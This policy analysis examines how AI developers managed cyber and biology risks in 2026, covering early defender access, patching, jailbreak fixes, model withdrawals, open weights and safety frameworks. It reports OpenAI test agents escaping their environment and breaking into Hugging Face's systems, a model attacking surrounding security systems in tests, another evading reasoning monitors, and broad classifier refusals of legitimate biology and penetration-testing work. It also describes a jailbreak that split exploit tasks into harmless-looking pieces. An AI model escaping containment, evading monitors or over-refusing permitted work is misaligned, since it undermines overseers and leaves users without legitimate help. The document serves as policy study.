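In *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (April 2026), OpenAI criticised the idea of restricting these models to a very small number of partners. It argued for including a larger group of defenders from the start, because attackers already had useful tools and better ones would spread soon. It proposed giving stronger abilities to more defenders, with stricter checks at each level, and reaching small hospitals and water utilities through the security companies that already serve them.

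Daybreak started in May with three versions of one model. The Hacker News (2026) lists GPT-5.5 with its normal safeguards, the same model with trusted access for verified defensive work, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refuses fewer requests and is for specialists such as authorised testers. Access to Daybreak's tools was still tightly controlled then, so Daybreak differed less from Glasswing than the argument implies.

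GPT-5.5-Cyber, the specialists' version, shows why OpenAI checks its users. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), an updated version turned 39.5% of the known flaws in one test into working attacks, compared with 26% for the standard model. Testers need this ability to prove that a flaw is dangerous, but a criminal with a stolen account could use it too.

Each additional organisation with access can repair something, but it might also let an attacker in. Suppose each has a 0.1% chance per year of doing so, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 5% with 50 organisations, 18% with 200 and 86% with 2,000. OpenAI reduces this risk by letting security companies build the model into their products, so that their customers benefit without using it directly. It extended this arrangement in August (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*,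 2026). A leaked account is less serious than leaked weights, because the developer can close the account.

OpenAI, too, concluded that patching had become the bottleneck. Its Patch the Planet programme pays security researchers to ask maintainers about their priorities, check the model's findings and patches, and remove duplicates before passing them on. OpenAI's *Daybreak* gives the results for 41 open-source projects: 858 issues, 263 patches and 143 patches that maintainers accepted. The accepted patches equal 17% of the issues and average 3.5 per project, compared with 0.9 per project from Anthropic's reports. OpenAI's projects volunteered for the help, so the difference doesn't prove that its method is better, but it is consistent with the idea that maintainers benefit more from a finished patch than from another report. Anthropic also includes a suggested patch where it can.

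OpenAI has published a much larger number for Codex Security, its code-scanning tool. By June, people had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and the tool had automatically marked over 500,000 as fixed. The second number is weak evidence of repair, because a finding can disappear when a programmer deletes or rewrites the code for some other reason. Both numbers count serious and trivial flaws together.

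The two companies' programmes have since become more alike. Both now have several levels of access and pay for help with open-source software. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks and maintainers. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that in June the companies and about 18 others founded Akrites, a shared team that handles security reports for important open-source projects. This could relieve the small groups these projects depend on. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard which found that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten people had written over 90% of the code added in a year.

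The size of subsidies and the number of findings still measure effort more than protection. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* proposes better measures for the security industry, including how many organisations are protected and whether the fixes work. Neither company has published such figures for its own programme.

### Why a head start helps more slowly in biology

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public before most biology researchers could use it for their work, because its classifiers diverted almost every biology question. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company accepted this so that people in other fields would not have to wait weeks or months for better classifiers. An update on 7 August reduced diverted biology questions by about 85%, which mainly helped patients, students and doctors. The classifiers still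 covered virology, toxicology and molecule design, so the model remained unsuitable for professional drug development.

Anthropic has since opened the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives vetted professionals access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser restrictions on biology. It could speed up work on vaccines and drugs, but it has no dashboard like Glasswing's to show how many countermeasures it has produced.

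Vetting users is harder in biology than in cybersecurity. A security company can prove that it owns a program or has permission to test it, and the AI developer can restrict the model to that program. Legitimate biological research is harder to separate from misuse because it sometimes requires dangerous material. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the germ the vaccine protects against. The AI developer has to judge the person and the institution as well as the request, and a state-backed weapons programme can look like an ordinary laboratory.

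Even with perfect vetting, early access would lead to protection more slowly in biology than in software. A report of a software flaw identifies the code that has to change, and a programmer can test the repair the same day. If a model identifies a biological danger, somebody still has to invent a countermeasure. Defenders in biology also can't tell which of many possible threats an attacker will choose, whereas a defender and an attacker who search the same program with the same model will probably find many of the same flaws.

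A head start of 180 days would give even a fairly slow company time to fix a software flaw, provided the maintainers have time to write the patch. A patch that takes two weeks to write and 43 days to install is in place after 57 days. By contrast, the first efficacy result for a COVID-19 vaccine came 303 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. A head start in biology would also come before any outbreak. Researchers could design a vaccine and test its safety, but with nobody catching the disease, an ordinary trial couldn't show whether the vaccine prevents it.

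A deadline can't speed this up much, because no single company is responsible for protecting people against a virus, and publishing the danger would not give anyone a fix to install. The software that screens DNA orders is an exception because its makers can patch it, but even there the repair took ten months.

Defenders could still use the time for work that doesn't depend on a particular outbreak. In 2025, Uganda started a vaccine trial within four days because it had doses and a plan ready. Preparation like this depends more on money, factories and staff than on access to a model, so it can begin before any developer has a dangerous model to hold back. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* finds that models' scores on biological tasks are rising steadily, and urges the US government to develop ways to recognise a sudden jump in advance.

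Some of this slow work would also last longer than a patch. A patch fixes one flaw, and the next model may find another in the same program. Good ventilation keeps protecting people from airborne viruses, including new ones, after the head start ends.

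## Correcting a released model and the limits set by open weights

Patches and vaccines make the world less vulnerable to misuse of a released model. The developer can also change the model itself so that it stops giving dangerous help. Suppose a criminal uses a model to find a flaw in a hospital's software. A better safeguard on the model keeps the next criminal from doing the same, but the first criminal still knows about the flaw, which remains until someone patches the software.

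If a model runs on its developer's servers, fixing the model can be much faster than repairing the harm it has done. The developer can't fix copies of the weights that people have downloaded.

### How developers correct a hosted model

A developer first has to notice a problem, such as a jailbreak, which is a technique for getting around the safeguards. It can then train a classifier to catch the technique, close the accounts of people who misuse the model, or withdraw the model. Users don't have to install anything, because their next request goes through the new classifier.

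Noticing a jailbreak requires records of what users do. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and admits that the policy has a real downside with customers.

A narrow jailbreak gets a model to help with one specific task, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous help. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June, but the company thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant. It therefore sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past them still reaches only harmless help. Widening this margin means refusing more legitimate work.

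### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. When the US government learned of their report, it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic.

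The order reached Anthropic by letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone. Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* about seven hours after the order arrived.

Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the administration feared hostile actors could get around the safeguards. Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Most of the details come from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the problem look small, and the government's letter gave no specifics. But if the company is right, the withdrawal did little to hinder attackers, who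 could use another model.

The suspension took more away from everyone else. Fable 5, which Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, was unavailable for about 18 days, though older Claude models still worked. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes a letter in which more than a hundred executives complained that defenders had lost the best models. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, warned that the restriction left companies less time to prepare for attackers with similar tools. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that OpenAI, at the administration's request, first released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners.

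The restrictions ended in two steps. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. On 30 June it lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also stops harmless programming requests more often than before.

Anthropic promised the government early access to future models for testing. It also began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft rates jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work they take to use and how easily others can find them. If Anthropic's tests are right, the jailbreak that led to the June order would score low on added ability.

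The withdrawal took hours, and the correction took less than three weeks, including the negotiations. Few repairs to widely used software are that fast. But Anthropic could withdraw and correct the model only because it had kept control of the weights.

### Why nobody can recall open weights

After an open release, a developer can no longer monitor use, ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK's AI Security Institute. Users can often remove the safeguards that come with the weights, such as refusal training. The developer can publish a safer version later, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep it. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* adds that users can weaken the safeguards by accident when they train a model further.

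An open model can also become more dangerous after its release. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and made its successor, GLM-5.3, solely by training that model further. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, this raised the score on ExploitBench, which tests how well a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, from 24.4% to 54.4%. Anyone with enough skill and computing power could have tried something similar with the public weights. Few criminals have Z.ai's resources, but a developer that tests only the model it is about to publish may still underestimate what people will do with it a year later.

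Z.ai seems to have taken the risk seriously. In August it delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, who knew of no other Chinese lab that had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying weights. But most companies need more than two weeks to install a patch. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would have no control over the model after releasing the weights. The weights are now public, and the model's page, *GLM-5.3*, explains how to run it locally.

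### Adaptation buffers and lead time

Nobody can take back an ability once it is widely available, so defenders have to do as much as they can before then. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner called this period an adaptation buffer, the time when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can still prepare.

The buffer is limited because the cost of matching a given level of performance falls quickly. Toner writes that an ability which first requires a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. Governments may be able to track the few companies that train the most advanced models, but keeping a fixed ability scarce, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, means watching more people every year. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon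 needs less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land is a suspect.

Toner therefore opposes trying to keep dangerous abilities scarce forever, but she supports delaying their spread to give society time to adapt. In her scheme, the buffer starts when people can clearly foresee an ability and ends when it is widely available. Lead time is the part that comes after the first model has the ability, so

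adaptation buffer = advance warning + lead time.

If testers foresee an ability six months before it appears, and open models match it six months after, defenders have a year to prepare. They can spend the first six months on work that doesn't need the model, such as replacing old equipment or building up stockpiles. In the second six months, vetted defenders can use the model too. Better forecasts give defenders more time even if nobody can slow the spread of the ability.

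Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. She also warned that a buffer could be too short if AI advanced very fast, or if someone found a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking.

### How far open models are behind

To measure how far open models lag behind closed ones, testers give both the same tasks, find the closed model that did about as well as the best open one, and count the months between their releases. In the latest figure for hacking, from October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3, the best open model on its index of hacking ability, six to seven months behind the best closed models.

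AISI tested GLM-5.2 in two ways. In the first, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, some at beginner level and others at expert level. The second was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open model was further behind on the simulated attack, although AISI considers that result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind.

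Other estimates of the lag are similar. The research group Lyptus found a lag of 5.7 months in offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

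| Tester | Open model | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attack | Just under 7 |
| Lyptus | Open models as a group | Offensive hacking | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026 | General | 4 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 |

The true lag may be longer, because developers can tune a model to do well on familiar public tests. *How far behind are open models* compared public with private tests and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

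The lag also depends on the task. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 did slightly better than Claude Mythos 5 at finding known flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but much worse at exploiting them (54.4% against 78.0%). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that Kimi K3, another leading open model, did significantly worse than the best closed models. It never achieved the most serious kind of break-in on 41 exploitation tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20.

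An average lag also can't predict how long open models will take to match a sudden jump in capability. AISI makes this point about Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had observed.

The hacking figures don't apply to biology, and AISI warns against using them to draw conclusions about other abilities. The lag in general ability is a poor substitute, since a model can be good at programming and bad at laboratory work. Six to seven months is a reasonable estimate of lead time for hacking, but there is no comparable measurement for biology.

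### Comparing remediation time with lead time

Let *R* again be the remediation time and *G* the lead time. If *R* is shorter than *G*, delaying wide access can give defenders enough time to close the exposure before attackers can use the ability freely. If *R* is longer, defenders can close only part of the exposure during the delay, and lasting barriers have to keep attackers from exploiting the rest.

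How large that part is depends on the ratio of the two times. Suppose defenders start as soon as the ability appears and work at a steady pace, so that the share still exposed falls evenly to zero over the time *R*. Attackers get the ability after the time *G* and then attack at a steady rate. Compared with no lead time at all, the exposure that remains is

(1 − *G*/*R*)².

With a lead time of 6.5 months and a repair that takes a year, 21% of the exposure remains. If the repair takes four years, 75% remains, and six more months of delay would only cut this to 55%.

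| Case | Remediation time | Compared with 6–7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | Days to weeks | Much shorter |
| Company network | Median of 43 days for flaws that organisations fully patch | Shorter, except for systems that nobody patches |
| Cryptography | Four years or more for many owners | Much longer |
| New pathogen | About two years for COVID-19 | Longer, and it starts only with the outbreak |

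A browser maker with early access can find and fix hundreds of flaws well before open models catch up. But every update exposes users again, because a published fix can reveal the flaw before it reaches them. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix because some users update slowly. Even so, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Shortening the time between publishing a fix and shipping it would solve this problem, whereas delaying a model's release further would not.

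A company that receives a patch for its network early in the lead time can usually install it with months to spare, but many patches may arrive too late for that because open-source projects have a backlog. Machines that nobody will ever patch need to be isolated or replaced, however long the delay.

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to migrate the cryptography in their own systems in about seven months, so even they would barely finish within the lead time. Most other system owners would not finish in time, and no delay protects data that attackers have already copied. The lag between models may also be the wrong measure, because once someone publishes a mathematical attack, anyone can use it without the model that found it, and nobody can withdraw it. This is a good reason for the companies to keep their methods secret while owners migrate.

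Defenders can use a delay to prepare for an epidemic caused by a new pathogen, but they can't finish a vaccine before the pathogen exists. Society therefore also needs barriers that last longer than the delay.

A classifier on a hosted model can't be a lasting barrier to misuse on its own, because attackers can switch to an open model once one has the same ability. Companies that screen DNA orders can refuse dangerous orders whichever model the customer used. Developers could also agree never to publish the weights of models with certain abilities, but this works only if every capable developer keeps to the agreement.

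### Whether one developer can buy time

One objection to holding a model back is that somebody else will release a similar one anyway. The Centre for Future Generations notes that one company can freely publish what another considers too dangerous to release openly. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that during the June withdrawal, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day after the US restricted access to Anthropic's models.

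One developer can end the lead time early by publishing its weights, even though it can't extend the lead time indefinitely. Suppose company A develops an ability in January, B in July and C the following January, and that B and C publish their weights at once. If A also publishes at once, defenders get no lead time. If A withholds its weights, they get six months, even if A withholds them for longer. They get a year only if B withholds its weights too. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, so GLM-5.2 didn't fill the gap that Fable 5 left.

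A leading developer may have more influence if its rivals use distillation, which means training their models on the answers of its stronger ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind at hacking. If so, a developer that blocks its model's dangerous answers could also slow the progress of rivals that train on them. GLM-5.3 is evidence against relying on this, because Z.ai improved the model's hacking ability by letting it practise in simulated environments.

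Governments could try to hold back B and C too. But the White House's voluntary reviews reportedly cover only certain closed models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### Open models in the hands of defenders

Open models also help defenders, who can run them on their own machines without sending confidential data to anyone. They can be very cheap. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the cheaper model did not get as far. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and offers to scan open-source projects.

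The best example comes from Hugging Face, which hosts open models. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Safeguards on leading US models prevented those models from helping with the investigation, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

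Delangue's argument works best for defenders who can act on what the model finds. A browser maker can protect its users within days of discovering a flaw, but a hospital that learns about a flaw in its pumps may wait years for a repair. An attacker with the same model can use the flaw at once. Developers could give defenders most of the benefit through trusted access, without publishing weights, but Hugging Face's experience shows that this didn't work when a defender urgently needed it. Until trusted access works in urgent cases, some defenders will have good reason to keep an open model ready.

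## How developers' rules and releases treat the three domains

AI developers' written rules mention remediation mostly as a reason to monitor a risk. It has little visible influence on how high the thresholds are, and even less on the release decisions of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI both widened access when they judged their safeguards good enough, and neither tied the date to defenders' progress on repairs.

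### OpenAI's test for which risks to track

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the dangerous abilities that the company tests for in its new models. An ability gets on the list if the harm it could cause meets five criteria. The harm must be plausible, measurable and severe. It must also be "net new", meaning that people couldn't have caused it with the tools of 2021. The fifth criterion is that the harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable", by which OpenAI means that people feel it immediately, or that it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

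A harm can pass the last test by being either immediate or irremediable, so even an easily repaired harm can pass. An attack that shuts down a hospital's computers harms patients at once, even if the hospital restores its systems the next day. A nerve agent also passes on speed alone. An epidemic builds up over weeks, so it probably passes only if it is irremediable, which isn't obvious. Vaccines were a feasible remedy for COVID-19, but half of the world waited about two years for a full course. The test sets no time limit for a remedy, so it doesn't settle such a case.

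OpenAI doesn't say which half of the test each domain passed. It applies the second half most clearly to a risk outside the three domains, AI that speeds up its own development, which it calls "potentially irremediable".

The five tests don't determine how much ability is too much. For that, OpenAI has two capability thresholds in each domain.

| Level | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | What OpenAI requires |
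|---|---|---|---|
| High | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | Safeguards before release |
| Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people | Finds and exploits zero-days in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Safeguards during development too, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them |

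OpenAI mentions remediation once more in its reasons for the Critical level in biology, where it says that a new agent that is deadly and spreads easily could kill millions of people, "with few available societal safeguards". It gives no similar reason for the cybersecurity levels, so it probably had the lack of countermeasures in mind when it wrote the biology thresholds. But it doesn't specify a repair time that would make a level stricter, and a Critical model triggers the same halt in both domains.

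OpenAI's threshold for High capability looks lower in biology, where helping a novice is enough, than in cybersecurity, where the model has to automate the work. OpenAI was preparing for High capability in biology in June 2025, before it first released a model that it treated as High in cybersecurity, in February 2026. A lower threshold would explain that order, but so would models getting good at biology sooner, and there is no common scale for comparing the two domains.

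According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment and check that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In effect, this rule is for when the lead time has run out, and it applies whether defenders have finished their repairs or barely started.

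OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its duties under California's law on catastrophic AI risks and the EU's code. Its threshold for harm is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, while the *Preparedness Framework* starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Yet the top two capability levels for biology and chemistry are almost word for word the same in both documents. If OpenAI had calculated these levels from the amount of harm it was willing to accept, they should differ between the two documents. The similar wording suggests that the levels more likely describe recognisable jumps in ability.

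When deciding whether to accept the remaining risk under the second document, OpenAI considers the scale and probability of harm and the strength of its safeguards. Repair time could affect the scale of harm, but OpenAI doesn't list it as a factor.

### Rules at Meta, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the EU

OpenAI credits Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, as one source of its five tests. Meta's framework contains a test with the same name and nearly the same wording as one of OpenAI's, and Meta also uses it to choose which outcomes to guard against. Meta was then publishing the weights of its main models, so it could not count on correcting a model after release.

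The European Commission's chapter covers speed in the most detail, because its six traits of systemic risk include harm that outpaces mitigation and harm that takes extraordinary time to undo. But companies use these traits to look for risks beyond the four that the code always requires them to assess: attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. The traits therefore don't affect whether companies assess software, biology and chemistry, and the companies set their own levels for each.

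Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives the company's current thresholds. For chemical and biological weapons, a model reaches CB-1 if it significantly helps people with basic technical training to obtain and use known weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones. In cybersecurity, a Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known attack methods but still depends on people for large operations, while a Tier 2 model can run whole operations alone and develop new methods. None of the four definitions mentions how long the harm would take to counter.

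Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 abilities and placed it in Tier 1, each the lower level in its domain. It still added safeguards in both domains because the model was so capable. The thresholds alone would not have been enough to predict how strict the release was.

Anthropic considers repair time in one place, but only the time needed to repair its own safeguards. Its draft severity scale, published in July 2026, lets the company raise a jailbreak's rating if nobody can fix the jailbreak soon, for example because it exploits a fundamental ability of the model.

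Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) sets levels for biological, chemical and cyber misuse by whether a model gives attackers enough help to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. Expected harm depends on repair time, so a company can consider remediation under this wording without a separate test. If it applied the wording literally, it would have to estimate how fast each kind of harm can be countered.

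| Rules | Remediation | Severity | Differences between domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Half of one test for tracking a risk, and part of the reason for the Critical level in biology | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Biology and chemistry share their levels, and biological tests come first |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Not among the factors listed for accepting a risk | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident | Much the same |
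| Meta, 2025 | Half of one test for selecting outcomes | Catastrophic outcomes | Cyber outcomes separate from chemical and biological ones |
| EU code | Two related traits for finding additional risks | Significant impact across the EU market | Cyber separate from chemical and biological |
| Anthropic | Not in the definitions of its levels | Catastrophic damage, for chemical and biological weapons | Chemistry and biology share two levels, and cyber has two tiers |
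| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Could enter through expected harm | Severe scale | Cyber separate from chemical and biological |

### Claude Fable from June to November 2026

Biology had the broadest restrictions when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June. Earlier models had blocked only a narrow range of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic said it went much further with Fable 5 because it had become more worried about well-resourced attackers and because models had become better at real scientific work. In cybersecurity, the classifiers covered every stage of an attack, but Anthropic did not intend them to block ordinary programming. Few people noticed either restriction, since classifiers of any kind intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

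The next table shows how the two domains developed. "Diverts" means that a weaker model answers instead.

| Date | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June, Fable 5 | Diverts offensive work to Opus 4.8 | Diverts most requests to Opus 4.8 |
| 1 July, return after the suspension | A stricter classifier diverts more harmless programming requests | No announced change |
| 7 August | No announced change | Diverts about 85% fewer biology requests, but still diverts dual-use research, now to Opus 5 |
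| 1 September, Fable 5.1 | Allows people to look for flaws in source code, and intervenes roughly 60% less for some users | Keeps Fable 5's safeguards |
| 9 November, Fable 5.2 | Blocks about 60% fewer requests than 5.1, but still blocks penetration testing and writing exploits | Blocks about 40% fewer biology requests than 5.1, but still blocks most research tasks |

*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports the July change. *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026) gives the September percentage, and *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the November percentages.

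Axios also reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions in September. This is almost certainly the August change again, because Anthropic kept the same biological safeguards for Fable 5.1. If we count it once and combine the figures, biology blocks had fallen by November to about

0.15 × 0.6 = 9%

of their level in June, and cybersecurity blocks to about 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. This is rough, since Anthropic measured the changes in different ways, but it suggests that biology blocks fell further. They also started from a much broader restriction.

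The number of blocks is a poor measure of strictness, because a better classifier can block fewer harmless requests without letting anything dangerous through. This is mostly what happened in biology, where Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts and retrained it to recognise more harmless questions.

Anthropic also changed what it permits in cybersecurity. In July, it sorted requests into four classes. It prohibited some outright, such as help with ransomware or with sabotaging a water system. It also blocked high-risk work that security professionals do every day, such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission), until it had better ways to check who was asking. It generally allowed lower-risk work, though the classifiers still stopped a large part of it as a precaution. It meant to allow purely defensive work, such as patching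 a known flaw.

Finding flaws fell into two of these classes. Anthropic wanted Fable to find flaws that other widely available models could also find, but it tried to block searches for flaws that only Fable could find. The rule for Fable 5.1 depends instead on the form of the software. According to Anthropic, anyone can now use the model to look for flaws in source code, which is what programmers write. It still refuses to search compiled programs, which are what users usually receive, because attackers more often have only the compiled version.

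The distinction works well for a company that keeps its source code private, because outsiders have no code to give Fable. It works less well for open-source software such as PHP. Anyone can read PHP's code, so an attacker can ask Fable 5.1 for flaws that a small team may need months to fix. Fable won't write the attack, but another model might. The testing firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get around Fable 5.1's safeguards and never got a complete working exploit from Fable alone. In four sessions, it got one by splitting the job into harmless-looking pieces and having a weaker model supply the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as well without Fable. However, these tests used flaws that were already public, so they don't show how much Fable would help an attacker by finding a new one.

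Biology is treated less strictly than cybersecurity in one respect. Blocked biology questions now go to Opus 5, while blocked cybersecurity questions still go to the older Opus 4.8. This may be because Opus 5 is good at hacking. In one test based on Firefox, it wrote working exploits in 131 of 250 attempts.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's first decision about a potentially Critical model came in cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent.

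More tests removed the doubt. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported on 1 September that Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when someone opened a web page. It had also found a way to take full control of a well-protected operating system. In a further test with 20 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web programs, it discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI rated the model Critical and released it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

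OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release in the meantime but did not stop all work. It had already paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, then continued smaller work under stricter controls, and restarted the largest paused training run on 28 August. The *Preparedness Framework* requires a halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's announcements do not give the date it specified them, so it is unclear whether the partial pause satisfied that rule.

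OpenAI justified the release by citing safeguards against people misusing the model and against the model attacking systems without permission. In a jailbreak test, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI can make Astra refuse more requests from accounts that look risky, and separate monitors can stop it in the middle of a task. In a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their task, Sol attempted an attack in 56% of cases and Astra in none.

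A refusal rate of 91.5% would not be enough by itself, because an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would still have about an 83% chance of success. OpenAI therefore also relies on classifiers and account checks. Another layer consists of monitors that read the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, acknowledges that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes while reasoning, and that in some tests it evaded these monitors when OpenAI instructed it to.

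None of the three announcements gives patching speed as a reason for the delay or the release. OpenAI writes that advanced models should help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers find them, but it set no target for how many flaws defenders should fix before the release. The dates also make it unlikely that OpenAI was waiting for patches. The 27 days are shorter than Verizon's 43-day median for company networks, and OpenAI was still reporting the two new browser flaws to the maintainers on 1 September, two days before it released the model.

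OpenAI released Astra to the public without its advanced cybersecurity functions, which it gave first to a small group of testers and planned to extend through Daybreak. OpenAI said it did this to prevent misuse, though the delay also gives defenders a head start. On the day OpenAI rated Astra Critical, Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two cyber tiers, but it too limited the most dangerous functions to vetted users.

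### Severity, repair, measurement and commercial pressure

Severity is the reason the companies give most clearly. Anthropic accepted the frustration of legitimate biologists because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. OpenAI also cites severity as a reason for testing biology before chemistry. Slow repair is part of what makes an epidemic so severe, so the companies may be taking it into account without naming it, but nothing they have published confirms this.

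If repair time had a large influence of its own, it should be visible within cybersecurity, where some systems take a day to fix and others take years. Anthropic's four classes show little sign of it. A security assessment of a factory controller, which may go unpatched for years, is in the same class as a penetration test of an ordinary website. In July, Anthropic counted research tests of TLS, the encryption that protects most web traffic, as low-risk, although weaknesses in cryptography can take a decade to repair. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced safeguards against new attacks on common cryptography, which is closer to what we would expect if repair time mattered. They did so after their own models had found weaknesses.

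Anthropic uses one argument that depends on repair. The company justifies letting Fable find some flaws on the grounds that defenders gain more from knowing what to fix than attackers gain from the same reports, which is true only if somebody fixes the flaws. The corresponding argument is much weaker in biology, where a researcher who learns of a danger still has no countermeasure. This difference would be a good reason to treat the two domains differently, but Anthropic doesn't make the comparison.

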